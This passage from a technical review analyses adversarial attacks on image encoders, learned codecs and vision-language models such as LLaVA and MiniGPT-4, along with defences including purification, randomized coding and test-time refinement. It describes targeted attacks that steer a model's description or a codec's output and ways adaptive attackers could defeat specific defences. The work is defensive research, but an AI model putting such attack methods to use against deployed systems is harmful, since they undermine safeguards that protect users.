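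Several alarms from the same sender are also stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm. Xu and colleagues found that their detector flagged 20–25% of attempts that had failed to fool the classifier. Such alarms could expose an attacker who experiments on a live system, but not one who has a copy of the encoder and submits only the finished forgery.

### What would a usable threshold need?

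The operator needs to know how similarity scores are distributed for the clean pictures the service receives. Published thresholds are a poor substitute. Clean pictures had an average similarity score of 0.91 after blurring in the 2026 ImageBind test and 0.75 in the 2023 one. The two tests used the same encoder but different pictures and probably a different blur. A threshold of 0.8 looks reasonable for the 2026 test, but would flag about 70% of the clean pictures in the 2023 test.

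Texture matters because a blur changes a finely detailed picture more than a smooth one. In *Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models*, Tsai, Ko and colleagues (2024) used the same before-and-after rule with DINOv2 to detect AI-generated pictures rather than attacks. Their scores run from 50 for guessing to 100 for perfect separation of real and generated pictures. Blurring averaged 86.7 on faces but only 53.9 on general subjects. For faces from one generator, measuring how much detail the blur removed gave a score of 98.6 without the encoder.

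An honest user who uploads a generated portrait could therefore trigger a false alarm. Photographs of gravel, fabric or foliage might do the same, although nobody seems to have measured this for attack detection. Earlier JPEG compression also affects the test because it removes some fine detail, and Tsai and colleagues found that their blur method worked much less well on compressed pictures.

Naturally blurred pictures cause the opposite problem. Two successive Gaussian blurs are equivalent to one whose σ is the square root of the sum of the two squared σ values. If a picture's natural blur has a σ of 3 pixels, a further blur of 1.2 pixels raises it only to 3.2, so the embedding should barely move. Such pictures will seldom trigger an alarm, but if they make up much of the reference set, the operator will set the threshold too strictly and flag sharp pictures.

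The encoder's training pictures are also a bad reference set. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, blurred pictures and compared their embeddings before and after in LLaVA, an openly available model that answers questions about images. The embeddings of training pictures generally moved less than those of unfamiliar ones, by enough to help identify what the model had been trained on. A threshold calibrated on training pictures would again be too high for new ones.

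The reference set also has to be large. If a detector raises no false alarms on n unattacked pictures, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). For 100 pictures, as in both ImageBind tests, that is 3%. Confirming a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pictures without a false alarm.

Newer detectors that don't use blurring have the same problem. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a picture matches ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and uses 200 clean pictures from the same source to work out how to combine the ten scores. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also compares pictures with a set of phrases, but trains a small network to interpret the results. Two hundred pictures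 may be enough to combine ten scores, but even if none of them caused a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could be 1.5%. If 1 picture in 10,000 were an attack, more than 99% of alarms would then be false.

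## What can be done for a codec that must give the picture back?

Any detail that blurring removes before encoding will be missing from the decoded picture, whether or not anyone attacked the image. Song, Choi and Han (2024), in *A Training-Free Defense Framework for Robust Learned Image Compression*, reject blurring and colour rounding for this reason. *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* (2021) also rules out random resizing and JPEG compression because they made coding worse even without an attack.

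Sharpening the picture afterwards doesn't help much. Suppose a distant fence appears as columns of pixels that alternate between 20 brightness levels above the average and 20 below. A blur with σ = 1 leaves about 1.4% of this pattern, or 0.3 of a level, which disappears when the software rounds to whole levels. Even without rounding, restoring the fence would mean multiplying the finest patterns by about 70, and a codec error of one level in those patterns would grow to about 70 levels.

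### How learned image compression works

A learned codec has an encoder that turns a picture x into a grid of numbers and a quantiser that rounds them to ŷ. An entropy model then estimates how probable each rounded value is, so that common values get short codes. The decoder rebuilds the picture x̂ from ŷ. Training minimises

$$L=-\log_2 P(\hat{y})+\lambda\,d(x,\hat{x})$$

The first term is the size of the file in bits. A value with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The second term is the distortion d, often the mean squared error. A larger λ gives better pictures and bigger files.

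Engineers usually state file size in bits per pixel. An uncompressed colour picture takes 24, and the codecs in this section typically need about 1 or less. They state quality in decibels (dB), as the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{typical error}}$$

The typical (root mean square) error is about 2.5 brightness levels at 40 dB, 14 at 25 dB and 81 at 10 dB.

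JPEG AI is the first international standard for such codecs. A standard codec's design has to be public, so a defender should assume that the attacker has the whole codec.

### What can an attacker make a codec do?

The simplest attacks worsen one of the two terms in L. In examples from Song and colleagues, one altered picture needed 13.2 bits per pixel instead of 0.6, and another was reconstructed at 10 dB instead of 37. The victim can see that something has gone wrong in these cases, but a targeted attack can be harder to notice.

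#### Rebuilding a different picture

*Control Your View* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) showed that an attacker can make a codec turn one full-sized photograph into a rough copy of another. The sender submits what looks like the first photograph (the carrier), and the receiver sees something close to the second (the target).

Liang and colleagues write the codec as f(x) = x + η, where η is the reconstruction error. For most ordinary pictures, η is tiny compared with the difference between the carrier and the target. They call the set of pictures with such a small η the identity region, and the set of all other pictures the amplification region.

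An attacker can't move the codec's output far in the identity region. A perturbation budget of 0.08 of the brightness range allows a change of about 20 levels. If a pixel has the value 50 in the carrier and 200 in the target, the attacker can raise it to 70, and the codec will return about 70. PGD starts this way, blending in a faint copy of the target until it has used up the budget. To get closer, it has to find a picture in the amplification region, where the codec turns a small change into a large error, and then steer that error towards the target.

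Liang and colleagues followed this process by measuring the cosine similarity between the attacker's change and the faint ghost. In one run with a step size of 0.01, the similarity reached 0.82 by step 17, was still 0.78 at step 93, and fell to 0.21 by step 500, which they interpret as a move into the amplification region. With half the step size, it was still 0.74 at the end, so the attack never moved away from the ghost. Large steps, however, overshoot once the attack is inside the narrow amplification region. The new attack therefore starts with large steps and halves their size after each fifth of the run.

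They tested four codecs with 22 carriers and two targets. With a budget of 0.10, the average reconstruction matched the target at 18.3 to 23.2 dB, depending on the codec. That is a typical error of 18 to 31 levels, so the target's content was visible but its finer detail was not. The attack needs a lot of computation, with these results taking 1,500 to 40,000 steps per picture. Liang and colleagues compare the computation for a single forgery to that for training a small model.

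The forgeries also produced large files. With a budget of 0.08, the average size rose from 0.72 to 4.6 bits per pixel on one codec, from 0.11 to 0.99 on another and from 0.11 to 2.6 on a third. The fourth codec failed to finish encoding within five minutes. An operator could refuse pictures that need so many bits, but an attacker might evade this by adding file size to the attack's objective.

#### Different pictures with the same file

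A compressed file is much smaller than the original picture, so many pictures must compress to the same file. With JPEG, these pictures normally look alike. Madden, Dorje and Li (2025), in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, found that a learned codec can compress pictures that look quite different to exactly the same bits.

This matters most when someone signs the compressed file or stores a cryptographic fingerprint of it as proof of what a picture showed. An attacker could later produce a different picture that matches the same signature or fingerprint.

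The attacker starts from a carrier image and changes it to minimise the distance between its encoder output and the target's. The attacker ignores rounding and entropy coding, because two outputs that are close enough will round to the same values. Ordinary gradient descent either failed to get close enough or turned the carrier into the target. Madden and colleagues solved this by changing only every third row of pixels.

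The table shows how often the attack produced an exact match. The ranges cover three collections of pictures. A higher quality setting means a larger file.

| Quality setting | Two simple codecs | Codec with a better entropy model | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5–33% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 4–17% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 32–94% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 and above | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The forgeries were visibly different from their carriers. Madden and colleagues set no perturbation budget, and the average distance from a forgery to its carrier was 63–86% of its distance to the target. On a measure of structure, the forgeries were still much closer to the carrier than to the target, so they look like noisy versions of the carrier. That may be enough to dispute a signature, but it would probably not fool someone who inspects the picture.

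They also offer a theoretical account of JPEG's resistance, but it doesn't explain why JPEG's collisions look alike. If the pixels are independent random values with a standard deviation of 1, two pictures that a JPEG-like codec compresses to the same file differ by at most √2 per pixel, but two unrelated pictures also differ by √2. A more likely reason for the resemblance is that JPEG keeps the broad patterns that make up most of a photograph.

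Their mitigation is to run part of the codec at half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. It requires no retraining, although it may round some weights slightly. They discovered it by accident, when the attack failed on graphics cards that used faster, less precise arithmetic. At the lowest quality setting, half precision cut the attack's success rate to zero for all three codecs.

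Half precision probably wouldn't stop a determined attacker. The files are as small as before, so colliding pictures must still exist, and half precision only makes them harder for this search to find. Madden and colleagues tested the mitigation only against their own attack. Raising the quality setting to 5 also stopped every collision, but it made the files larger.

### Coding the picture two ways

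Before sending a picture, an encoder can decode its own output and check the result against the original. The defender of a classifier can't make an equivalent check, because they don't know the right answer for a new picture.

Song and colleagues based their defence on this check. The encoder first codes the picture as usual, decodes it and computes the loss L. It then applies a random transformation to the picture, codes and decodes that version, reverses the transformation and computes L again. It sends whichever version has the lower loss, along with a number that identifies which transformation the decoder should reverse.

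The transformations combine flips and quarter turns (8 cases) with stretches and shifts of up to 64 pixels in each direction (4,225 cases each). That makes about 143 million combinations, so the number identifying one takes 28 bits. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, this adds about 0.0004 bits per pixel.

Clean pictures lose almost nothing because the encoder can still choose the ordinary version. For example, stretching a picture and shrinking it again removes some detail, which raises the loss, so the encoder keeps the ordinary version. Song and colleagues also tried transforming every picture, without this choice, and got worse results on both clean and attacked pictures.

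The random version helps because moving the picture often breaks an attack, as it does for semantic encoders. In the two examples above, the defence brought the file size back down from 13.2 to 0.68 bits per pixel and the quality back up from 10 to 34 dB.

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, three codecs and attacks on file size with a budget of 4/255. The defence greatly reduced the damage from an oblivious attacker. The adaptive attacker averaged the loss over 24 random transformations at every step, looking for a change that would work under most of them. This attack did more damage, most clearly on one of the codecs, but the defended codecs still did much better against it than undefended codecs did against the oblivious attack. Both with and without an attack, the defence also beat a codec that the researchers had adversarially trained with a fast method.

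More random versions gave more protection, but the gains soon levelled off. With one random version, encoding time rose by 79% for the fastest codec (from 22 to 39 milliseconds) and by 4% and 10% for the two slower ones, where other steps take up most of the time.

However, the check compares the output with the adversarial image that the encoder received, so a successful defence also reproduces the attacker's perturbation. This is acceptable for a person, who sees only the carrier. But if the receiver passes the picture to a semantic encoder, and the attacker designed the perturbation to fool that encoder as well, the attack may still work. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) proposes using a codec to clean pictures for a classifier, which requires a codec that does not reproduce small perturbations.

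### Which transformations work best?

A review from October 2026, *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), lists preprocessing, random transformations and combinations of several coded versions among the ways to protect a codec without changing its training. Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NIC-RobustBench*, compared nine such defences in a common scheme:

$$g(x)=T^{-1}\big(C(T(x))\big)$$

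Here T is a transformation, C is the complete codec, and T⁻¹ reverses T. A flip has an exact inverse, but the three purification networks in the comparison do not, so with them the user receives the purified picture.

The times below are for preparing a picture of 768 by 512 pixels.

| Defence | Exact inverse? | Time | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Yes | 0.8 ms | Effective |
| Random rotation | No | 4 ms | Interpolation damages the picture |
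| Best of eight flips and turns | Yes | 200 ms | Among the best for quality at a given file size |
| DISCO (purification) | None | 173 ms | Best average score |
| DiffPure (purification) | None | 307 ms | Most consistent score |
| MPRNet (purification) | None | 52 ms | Can add artefacts of its own |

*Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* proposes the "best of eight" defence, which codes the image under all eight combinations of flips and quarter turns and keeps the result closest to the input. It resembles Song and colleagues' method but uses a fixed list instead of random draws.

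The rankings depend on how one measures success. Bychkov and colleagues compare the defences mainly by a score that subtracts the similarity of the two outputs from the similarity of the two inputs:

$$\Delta=S(x,x')-S\big(g(x),g(x')\big)$$

S measures image quality, x is the clean picture and x′ is the attacked one. A positive Δ means the codec amplified the attack. But the score doesn't compare each output with its own input, so a codec that returned a plain grey square for every picture would get an excellent score, because its two outputs would be identical. Purification can also improve the score if it removes the same detail from both pictures.

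When Bychkov and colleagues plotted quality against file size, undefended codecs often did better than defended ones, even on attacked pictures. Random rotation looked poor in the main comparison but better in these plots, and is listed in the appendix among the most efficient defences. An operator who has to deliver good pictures should give more weight to the plots than to the main comparison.

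The good result for flipping is also puzzling. Bychkov and colleagues set out to test adaptive attackers, and a fixed flip shouldn't stop one. The attacker can flip the picture, attack the codec directly, and flip the result back within the same budget. Unless the codec happens to cope better with upside-down pictures, this should work as well as an attack on the undefended codec. They explain the result by saying perturbations don't carry over to the flipped picture, but that is true only of perturbations made without the flip.

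An operator could also choose a less vulnerable codec. Across 47 versions of ten codecs, larger models were generally easier to attack (a rank correlation of 0.72). Within a family, the versions that compress most strongly were the most robust, probably because they discard part of the perturbation along with fine detail. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern. But choosing a low quality setting has much the same drawback as blurring, and it can also make it easier to forge a matching file, since Madden and colleagues found collisions only at low settings.

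### Refining each picture before sending it

Instead of trying a few transformations, the encoder can search for a small correction that makes the codec work properly again. In August 2026, Liang, Pun and Lin (2026), in *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, proposed a version that needs only one step. For a received picture x_a, it looks for a correction δ that lowers

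$$r\big(E(x_a+\delta)\big)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x_a+\delta),x_a\big)-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{MS\text{-}SSIM}\big(f(x_a+\delta),x_a\big)$$

The first term is the estimated file size for the encoder output E. The second is the mean squared error between the rebuilt picture and the received one. The third rewards similar structure, measured by MS-SSIM, which equals 1 for identical pictures. In the experiments, λ₁ was 1,000 and λ₂ was 50.

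The correction starts as random noise of up to 0.04 of the brightness range, or about 10 levels. The encoder then computes the gradient and moves every value by 10 levels in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping each within 10 levels of the received picture. If the noise raised a value by 3 and the gradient shows that a decrease would lower the loss, the correction becomes −7. The encoder compresses the corrected picture and sends the result.

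The received picture can serve as its own label because a codec's job is to reproduce its input. With unlimited steps, refinement could never increase the loss, since it could always choose a correction of zero. One large step might increase it, so the method includes a final check that drops the correction if it doesn't help. Liang and colleagues turned this check off in their experiments to measure the correction by itself.

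They were surprised that one step was enough, because their attacks took hundreds. From how the optimisation behaves, they hypothesise that the adversarial pictures lie in a thin, curved tube. An attacker would have to follow the tube in small steps, while a defender could leave it with one large step sideways. The tube is a two-dimensional sketch of a space with over a million dimensions.

Unlike the method of Song and colleagues, refinement needs no change to the decoder and no extra number in the file, so it would be easier to add to a standard codec already in use. Both defences require the party that compresses the picture to be honest, though. A malicious device could skip the refinement.

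#### Results against adaptive attackers

Liang and colleagues tested two attackers who knew about the refinement. One ran the refinement but ignored its effect when computing gradients. The other also computed how the correction would respond to each change in the picture. They averaged the results over five codecs.

| Attack | Measure | No defence | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
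| Quality, 16/255 | PSNR | 9.90 dB | 24.58 dB | 25.00 dB |
| File size, 16/255 | Bits per pixel | 17.97 | 11.83 | 11.57 |
| Classification after decoding, 8/255 | Accuracy | 0.4% | 28.1% | not reported |

The typical error falls from about 82 brightness levels to about 15, which may be close to the best possible. The attack is designed to increase the error relative to the clean picture. If the quality score also measures error against the clean picture, a codec that reproduced the adversarial image perfectly would score only about 24 dB when the attack had shifted every value by the full 16 levels. Most of the remaining error would then be the attacker's perturbation, which the codec is supposed to reproduce.

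The average file size hides a big difference between codecs. Against the first attacker, refinement brought one codec almost completely back to normal, from 14.3 to about 1.1 bits per pixel. If all five codecs count equally in the average, the other four still averaged about 14.5 bits per pixel, more than half the size of uncompressed pictures.

In the classification attack, the classifier recognises the altered picture before compression but not afterwards. Liang and colleagues added the classifier's loss to the refinement objective and allowed a larger correction of 0.06, but the classifier still got nearly 72% of the pictures wrong. The codec's loss can be computed from the picture alone, whereas the classifier's loss also requires the correct class. The defender could use the classifier's answer for the uncompressed picture, but only as long as the attacker leaves that answer intact.

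These figures may overstate the protection. The second attacker had more information but did slightly less damage, which suggests that its gradients were no better. It used straight-through gradients for the refinement's sign and clipping operations, as the attack on dithering did. A stronger attacker might also average over the random starting noise.

#### Results against a steered reconstruction

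There is less evidence on the attack that turns one picture into another. Because that attack can take tens of thousands of steps, Liang and colleagues tested refinement only against an oblivious attacker, with a budget of 0.10. The table gives the quality of the rebuilt pictures and, in brackets, the bits per pixel.

| Codec | No defence | Random noise only | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCAE | 13.0 dB (1.31) | 19.1 dB (0.29) | 21.7 dB (0.14) |
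| CCA | 15.7 dB (4.08) | 21.5 dB (3.75) | 24.4 dB (1.97) |
| HiFi-VRIC | 12.6 dB (11.15) | 16.5 dB (9.72) | 24.0 dB (6.24) |

Adding random noise alone takes almost no computation, and it achieved about two thirds of the improvement in quality on the first two codecs and one third on the last. This fits the explanation that the amplification region is narrow, so a small disturbance can move a picture out of it. But an attacker who expected the noise could look for a forgery that tolerates it. Such an attack would be slow, because it would take thousands of steps per picture, but nobody has shown that it would fail.

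### Attacks on the radio signal

One 2026 result seems to suggest that some codecs need little protection. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* examines semantic communication systems in which the encoder turns a picture directly into radio symbols and is trained together with the decoder on a noisy channel. An attacker needed up to 14 to 16 times as much power to cause the same distortion in these systems as in classical ones, which compress the data and then add error-correcting codes.

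The decoder's smoothness, which explains this, comes from training with noise. If a change of size s in the received signal can alter the output by at most G times s, the attacker's power ρ must satisfy

$$\rho\ge\frac{\left(\sqrt{D_1}-\sqrt{D_0}\right)^2}{G^2}$$

D₀ is the distortion from ordinary channel noise, and D₁ is the distortion the attacker wants. With D₀ = 4, D₁ = 100 and G = 2, the attacker needs a power of at least (10 − 2)²/4 = 16. Making the decoder twice as smooth (G = 1) raises the minimum to 64. Classical error-correcting codes handle random noise well, but an attacker who knows their weak points can make decoding fail with a small, well-placed disturbance.

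The attacker in this comparison disturbs the received signal, after encoding. Someone who alters the picture attacks before encoding, and a small change δ to the picture changes the transmitted signal by about Jδ, where J is again the encoder's Jacobian. The bound limits how much the decoder can amplify a disturbance, but it does not limit J. If the encoder turns a barely visible change into a very different signal, even a very smooth decoder will rebuild the wrong picture.

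The comparison with classical systems also changes when the attacker alters the picture instead of jamming the signal. The attacker doesn't have to defeat the error-correcting code, because the classical system delivers the altered picture correctly. With an ordinary codec such as JPEG, the receiver then gets a picture that still looks like the carrier. The factor of 14 to 16 therefore applies to jamming, not to forged pictures.

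## Do purification and test-time adjustment do better than blurring?

Unlike blurring, purification is meant to remove the attack while keeping the picture's original detail. Test-time adjustment measures how the encoder responds to small changes and uses the result to correct each picture.

Several of these methods recover most of the lost accuracy in their developers' own tests, while reducing accuracy on clean pictures only slightly. But the tests used different encoders and attacks, and their main comparisons leave out plain blurring. Belousov and colleagues tested both purification and blurring. Heavy diffusion purification did better than blurring at classification under the SIA attack, but worse on clean pictures and in image search.

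### ZeroPur: moving towards the blurred copy

A classifier's defender, unlike a codec's, has no label to aim for. In ZeroPur, Liu and colleagues use a blurred copy of the picture as a substitute. The copy's embedding tends to lie roughly in the direction of the clean one, so the defender moves the picture that way in small steps:

$$x^{t+1}=x^{t}+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x\cos\big(f(x^{t}),\,f(\mathrm{blur}(x^{t}))\big)$$

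This is PGD run by the defender, with step size η. Each step moves the picture's embedding f closer to that of its blurred copy. The defender then blurs the new picture and repeats the step. In tests on CIFAR-10, similarity to the clean picture kept rising over the steps, which a single blur can't achieve.

On its own, this first stage, called Guided Shift, brought the accuracy of a ResNet-18 classifier on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures to 58.8%, but cut its accuracy on clean ones from 93.1% to 49.6%. Accuracy fell on clean pictures because they also drift towards their blurred copies.

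The second stage, Adaptive Projection, starts again from the received picture and keeps only the direction that the first stage found. Let g be the shift that Guided Shift caused in the network's internal features, and p the shift caused by a new candidate picture. The defender looks for a picture with a large dot product p·g. If g is (2, 1), a candidate that shifts the features by (2, 1) scores 5, and one that shifts them by (4, 2) scores 10, so the search continues past the point where the blurred copy stopped being useful. A penalty on the total change in features is meant to keep the features of clean pictures from shifting much, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

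The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks built around a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Pictures and classifier | Budget | Clean, no defence | Clean, ZeroPur | Attacked, ZeroPur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 93.1 | 92.6 | 69.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 71.6 | 52.5 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 8/255 | 74.6 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
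| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | not given | 63.8 | 67.4 |

The ImageNet result can't be a worst case, because an attacker could have done more harm by leaving the pictures unchanged, which gives 63.8% accuracy. The attack targeted the classifier without the defense and pushed each picture away from its correct class. Reversing that push may even help to reveal the class.

The defence's settings also seem to depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the same ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 92.6% in the L-infinity tests but 80.1% in the L2 tests. The clean images are the same in both, so Liu and colleagues must have changed the defence between tests, and an operator wouldn't know which version to use.

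Widening the blur from σ = 1.2 to 1.8 pixels cut a WideResNet's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 91.8% to 36.0%. For ResNet-18, replacing the blur with total-variation minimisation raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 69.6% to 76.0%.

Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and used BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). Like the straight-through attack on dithering, BPDA computes gradients as if the defence had returned the picture unchanged. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to about 40% for ResNet-18 and 34% for the WideResNet. They acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks are their defence's main weakness.

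Accuracy stayed near 70% when the classifier's training included blurred and otherwise altered pictures, which helps only an operator whose classifier was trained this way. Liu and colleagues report no running time, but each step needs a gradient through the network, so ZeroPur must take several times as long as plain classification.

### Diffusion purification: how much noise?

DiffPure, which Weili Nie and others introduced in 2022, cleans attacked pictures with a diffusion model, which removes noise a little at a time. The defender first adds random noise ε:

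$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{\text{adv}}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As t goes from 0 to 1, α falls from 1 to almost 0, so the picture fades and noise replaces it. The defender stops adding noise early, and the model then removes it. Ideally, the model also removes the attacker's pattern as part of the noise.

Too little noise leaves the pattern in place, while too much erases small details of the picture, which the model replaces with plausible but invented ones. DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every picture, using t = 0.075 in its L-infinity tests. On a common noise schedule, this corresponds to noise with a typical size of about 33 brightness levels, compared with about 14 at t = 0.03 and 6 at t = 0.01.

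Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, object that the diffusion model starts from a noisy picture that still contains the attack. They first smooth the picture, which is essentially a blur, then use a pretrained super-resolution model to redraw the fine detail. They report that their method runs on average 44 times as fast as existing diffusion defences.

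They also found that rounding attacked pictures to whole brightness levels alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 38%, while their smoothing filter raised it to 56%. Attack software often works with fractional values that an ordinary image file can't store, so purification may get credit for stopping attacks that saving the file would have stopped anyway.

#### Stopping when the embedding settles

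Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, choose the amount of noise separately for each picture. Their method, DiffCAP, works as follows:

1. Add a small amount of noise (0.01 on the scale of t) and compute the embedding.
2. Compare it with the embedding from the previous step.
3. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.96, stop and let the diffusion model remove the noise. Otherwise, add more noise and repeat.

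To set the threshold, they added noise to 100 clean pictures and their attacked versions until the step-to-step similarities of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, then used the clean group's average similarity at that point. Setting the threshold therefore requires examples of attacks.

The main tests used 500 pictures per collection and 100-step attacks that ignored the defence. The table shows the results for LLaVA. The caption score measures agreement with captions written by people, and the last two columns give percentage accuracy on questions about text in the picture.

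| Defence | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Text questions, clean | Text questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained JPEG layer | 113.3 | 77.2 | 34.6 | 21.1 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3 | 28.9 |

DiffCAP restores captions completely without lowering scores on clean pictures. On questions that require reading text, however, DiffCAP loses about nine points on clean pictures and DiffPure loses sixteen, probably because noise destroys the fine strokes that make up letters. DiffCAP would be worthwhile for these questions only if at least 23% of pictures were attacked, according to the break-even formula used earlier for blurring.

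DiffCAP also worked against a targeted attack, which tried to make another model, MiniGPT-4, describe a scene the attacker had chosen. Fu and colleagues measured how similar the model's answers were to the attacker's target text. The average similarity was 0.73 to 0.76 without a defence and 0.44 to 0.47 with DiffCAP. It was 0.42 for unattacked pictures, so DiffCAP removed most of the similarity the attack had added.

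DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds to purify each picture, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. Removing the noise takes most of that time, and DiffCAP is faster because it adds less noise.

Fu and colleagues also prove that enough noise restores the correct label, provided the classifier recognises clean pictures under the same noise. But the theorem doesn't explain their results. If the attacker shifts every value of a 224-by-224 picture by 2/255, and the classifier recognises 93% of noisy clean copies, the theorem requires noise with a standard deviation of about twice the full brightness range. No classifier can recognise pictures under that much noise.

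#### Attackers who know about DiffCAP

Fu and colleagues tested BPDA at a budget of 8/255, with and without EOT (expectation over transformation), which averages the attacker's gradients over several random runs of the defence. LLaVA's caption score on the same collection fell from 122 on clean pictures to 116 with BPDA alone and 115 with EOT added. The largest drop from an undefended model's clean score was about 15 points, on text questions, but most of it occurred because DiffCAP lowers the score even on clean pictures.

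These results are good if the attacks were strong, but there is some reason to doubt that they were. Averaging over the defence's randomness should help the attacker, yet it weakened the attack in four of the eight combinations of model and collection.

An attacker might also be able to exploit DiffCAP's stopping rule. Strengthening the "false stability" of attacked embeddings under weak noise could make DiffCAP stop after a step or two, leaving most of the attack in place.

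### CLIPure: cleaning the embedding

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) corrects a picture's embedding and leaves the picture itself unchanged. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class. The simpler version of CLIPure adjusts the picture's embedding to better match a caption that names no class, "a photo of a." The idea is that ordinary photographs match this caption better than attacked ones do, so raising the match should make the embedding more like an ordinary photograph's.

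The defender scales the embedding to length 1 and moves it in the direction that most increases its cosine similarity to the neutral caption. After ten such steps, CLIP classifies the result as usual. Without the scaling, Zhang and colleagues struggled to get above 10% accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures.

They used 1,000 test pictures from each collection and a 100-step AutoAttack that they describe as adaptive. The table gives accuracy in percent.

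| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 95.2 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| DiffPure (with other classifiers) | 90.1 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 44.4 |
| CLIPure, neutral caption | 95.6 | 91.1 | 76.3 | 72.6 |

The correction increased classification time from 0.36 to 0.41 milliseconds per picture, whereas DiffPure took 2.2 seconds. A second version of CLIPure, which uses part of the image generator DALL-E 2 to judge how normal an embedding is, was slower and slightly less accurate in these tests.

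These are the best figures of any defence in this section, but it's hard to see how the method could achieve them by cleaning embeddings. The gradient of a cosine always lies in the plane of the two vectors involved. However many steps the defender takes, the corrected embedding is therefore a mixture of the original embedding z and the neutral caption t̄:

$$z'=a\,z+b\,\bar{t}$$

The score for a class with caption t_c is then proportional to

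$$a\,(z\cdot t_c)+b\,(\bar{t}\cdot t_c)$$

The second term favours the same classes for every picture. Suppose "cat" lies closer to the neutral caption than "dog" does. If a and b are both positive, the correction moves steadily towards the caption, so it can fix an attacked cat that CLIP mistakes for a dog, but never an attacked dog that CLIP mistakes for a cat.

One possibility is that the steps overshoot. If *a* becomes negative, the first term reverses the order of the classes, and the correct class, which the attacker pushed down, may score highest. By the published formula, the paper's step size of 30 makes *a* negative on the first step for any picture whose similarity to the caption is above 0.033, and later steps can make it positive again. Such jumps would also make the gradients hard to follow, so the attack may often have failed to find a change that would fool even plain CLIP.

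Zhang and colleagues' BPDA test is inconclusive. BPDA left 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over 20 random runs, so it was weaker than AutoAttack. An attack with no pixel budget that altered pictures through an image generator reduced accuracy to 70.8%.

CLIPure also works only for tasks that use CLIP's single summary embedding. LLaVA uses a grid of embeddings, one for each part of the picture, which CLIPure does not change. When Fu and colleagues tested it on captioning with an attack budget of 4/255, LLaVA scored 3.4, compared with 3.1 without a defence.

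### Using CLIP's response to noise

Xing and colleagues based a defence called test-time counterattack on their finding of "false stability". In their account, the attacked embedding is trapped in the region where the attacker put it. The defender uses CLIP's image encoder to compute a second small change to the picture, which pushes the embedding away from that region. The method needs no training, no other model and no knowledge of the correct class.

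Noise alone may help. *On the Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* reports that adding Gaussian noise greatly improves CLIP's accuracy on attacked pictures. This needn't contradict Xing and colleagues, since false stability holds only under weak noise.

Brahma and Biswas (2026), in *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, combine detection with correction. They add noise at two strengths and measure how far the embedding drifts each time. For example, if a clean picture's drift grows from 0.20 to 0.22 (a 10% increase) and an attacked picture's from 0.10 to 0.15 (50%), a threshold of 30% would flag only the attacked picture.

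For correction, they compute an "anchor", the average embedding of several noisy copies:

$$f_{\text{anchor}}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(x+\delta_j)$$

A single copy (N = 1) gave erratic results, and more than ten brought no further benefit.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over 15 picture collections. CW is an optimisation-based attack by Carlini and Wagner.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | CW, 10 steps, 1/255 |
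|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 64.4 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Test-time counterattack | 60.1–63.0 | 21.5 | 39.2 |
| Brahma and Biswas | 60.9 | 48.7 | 49.9 |

The counterattack has two clean scores because it used more steps in the test with the larger budget. As Brahma and Biswas point out, a real user wouldn't know the attacker's budget. Their own defence keeps the same settings throughout, but it can lower clean accuracy, which fell from 83.9% to 72.7% on photographs of food. Both methods took about 0.1 seconds per picture.

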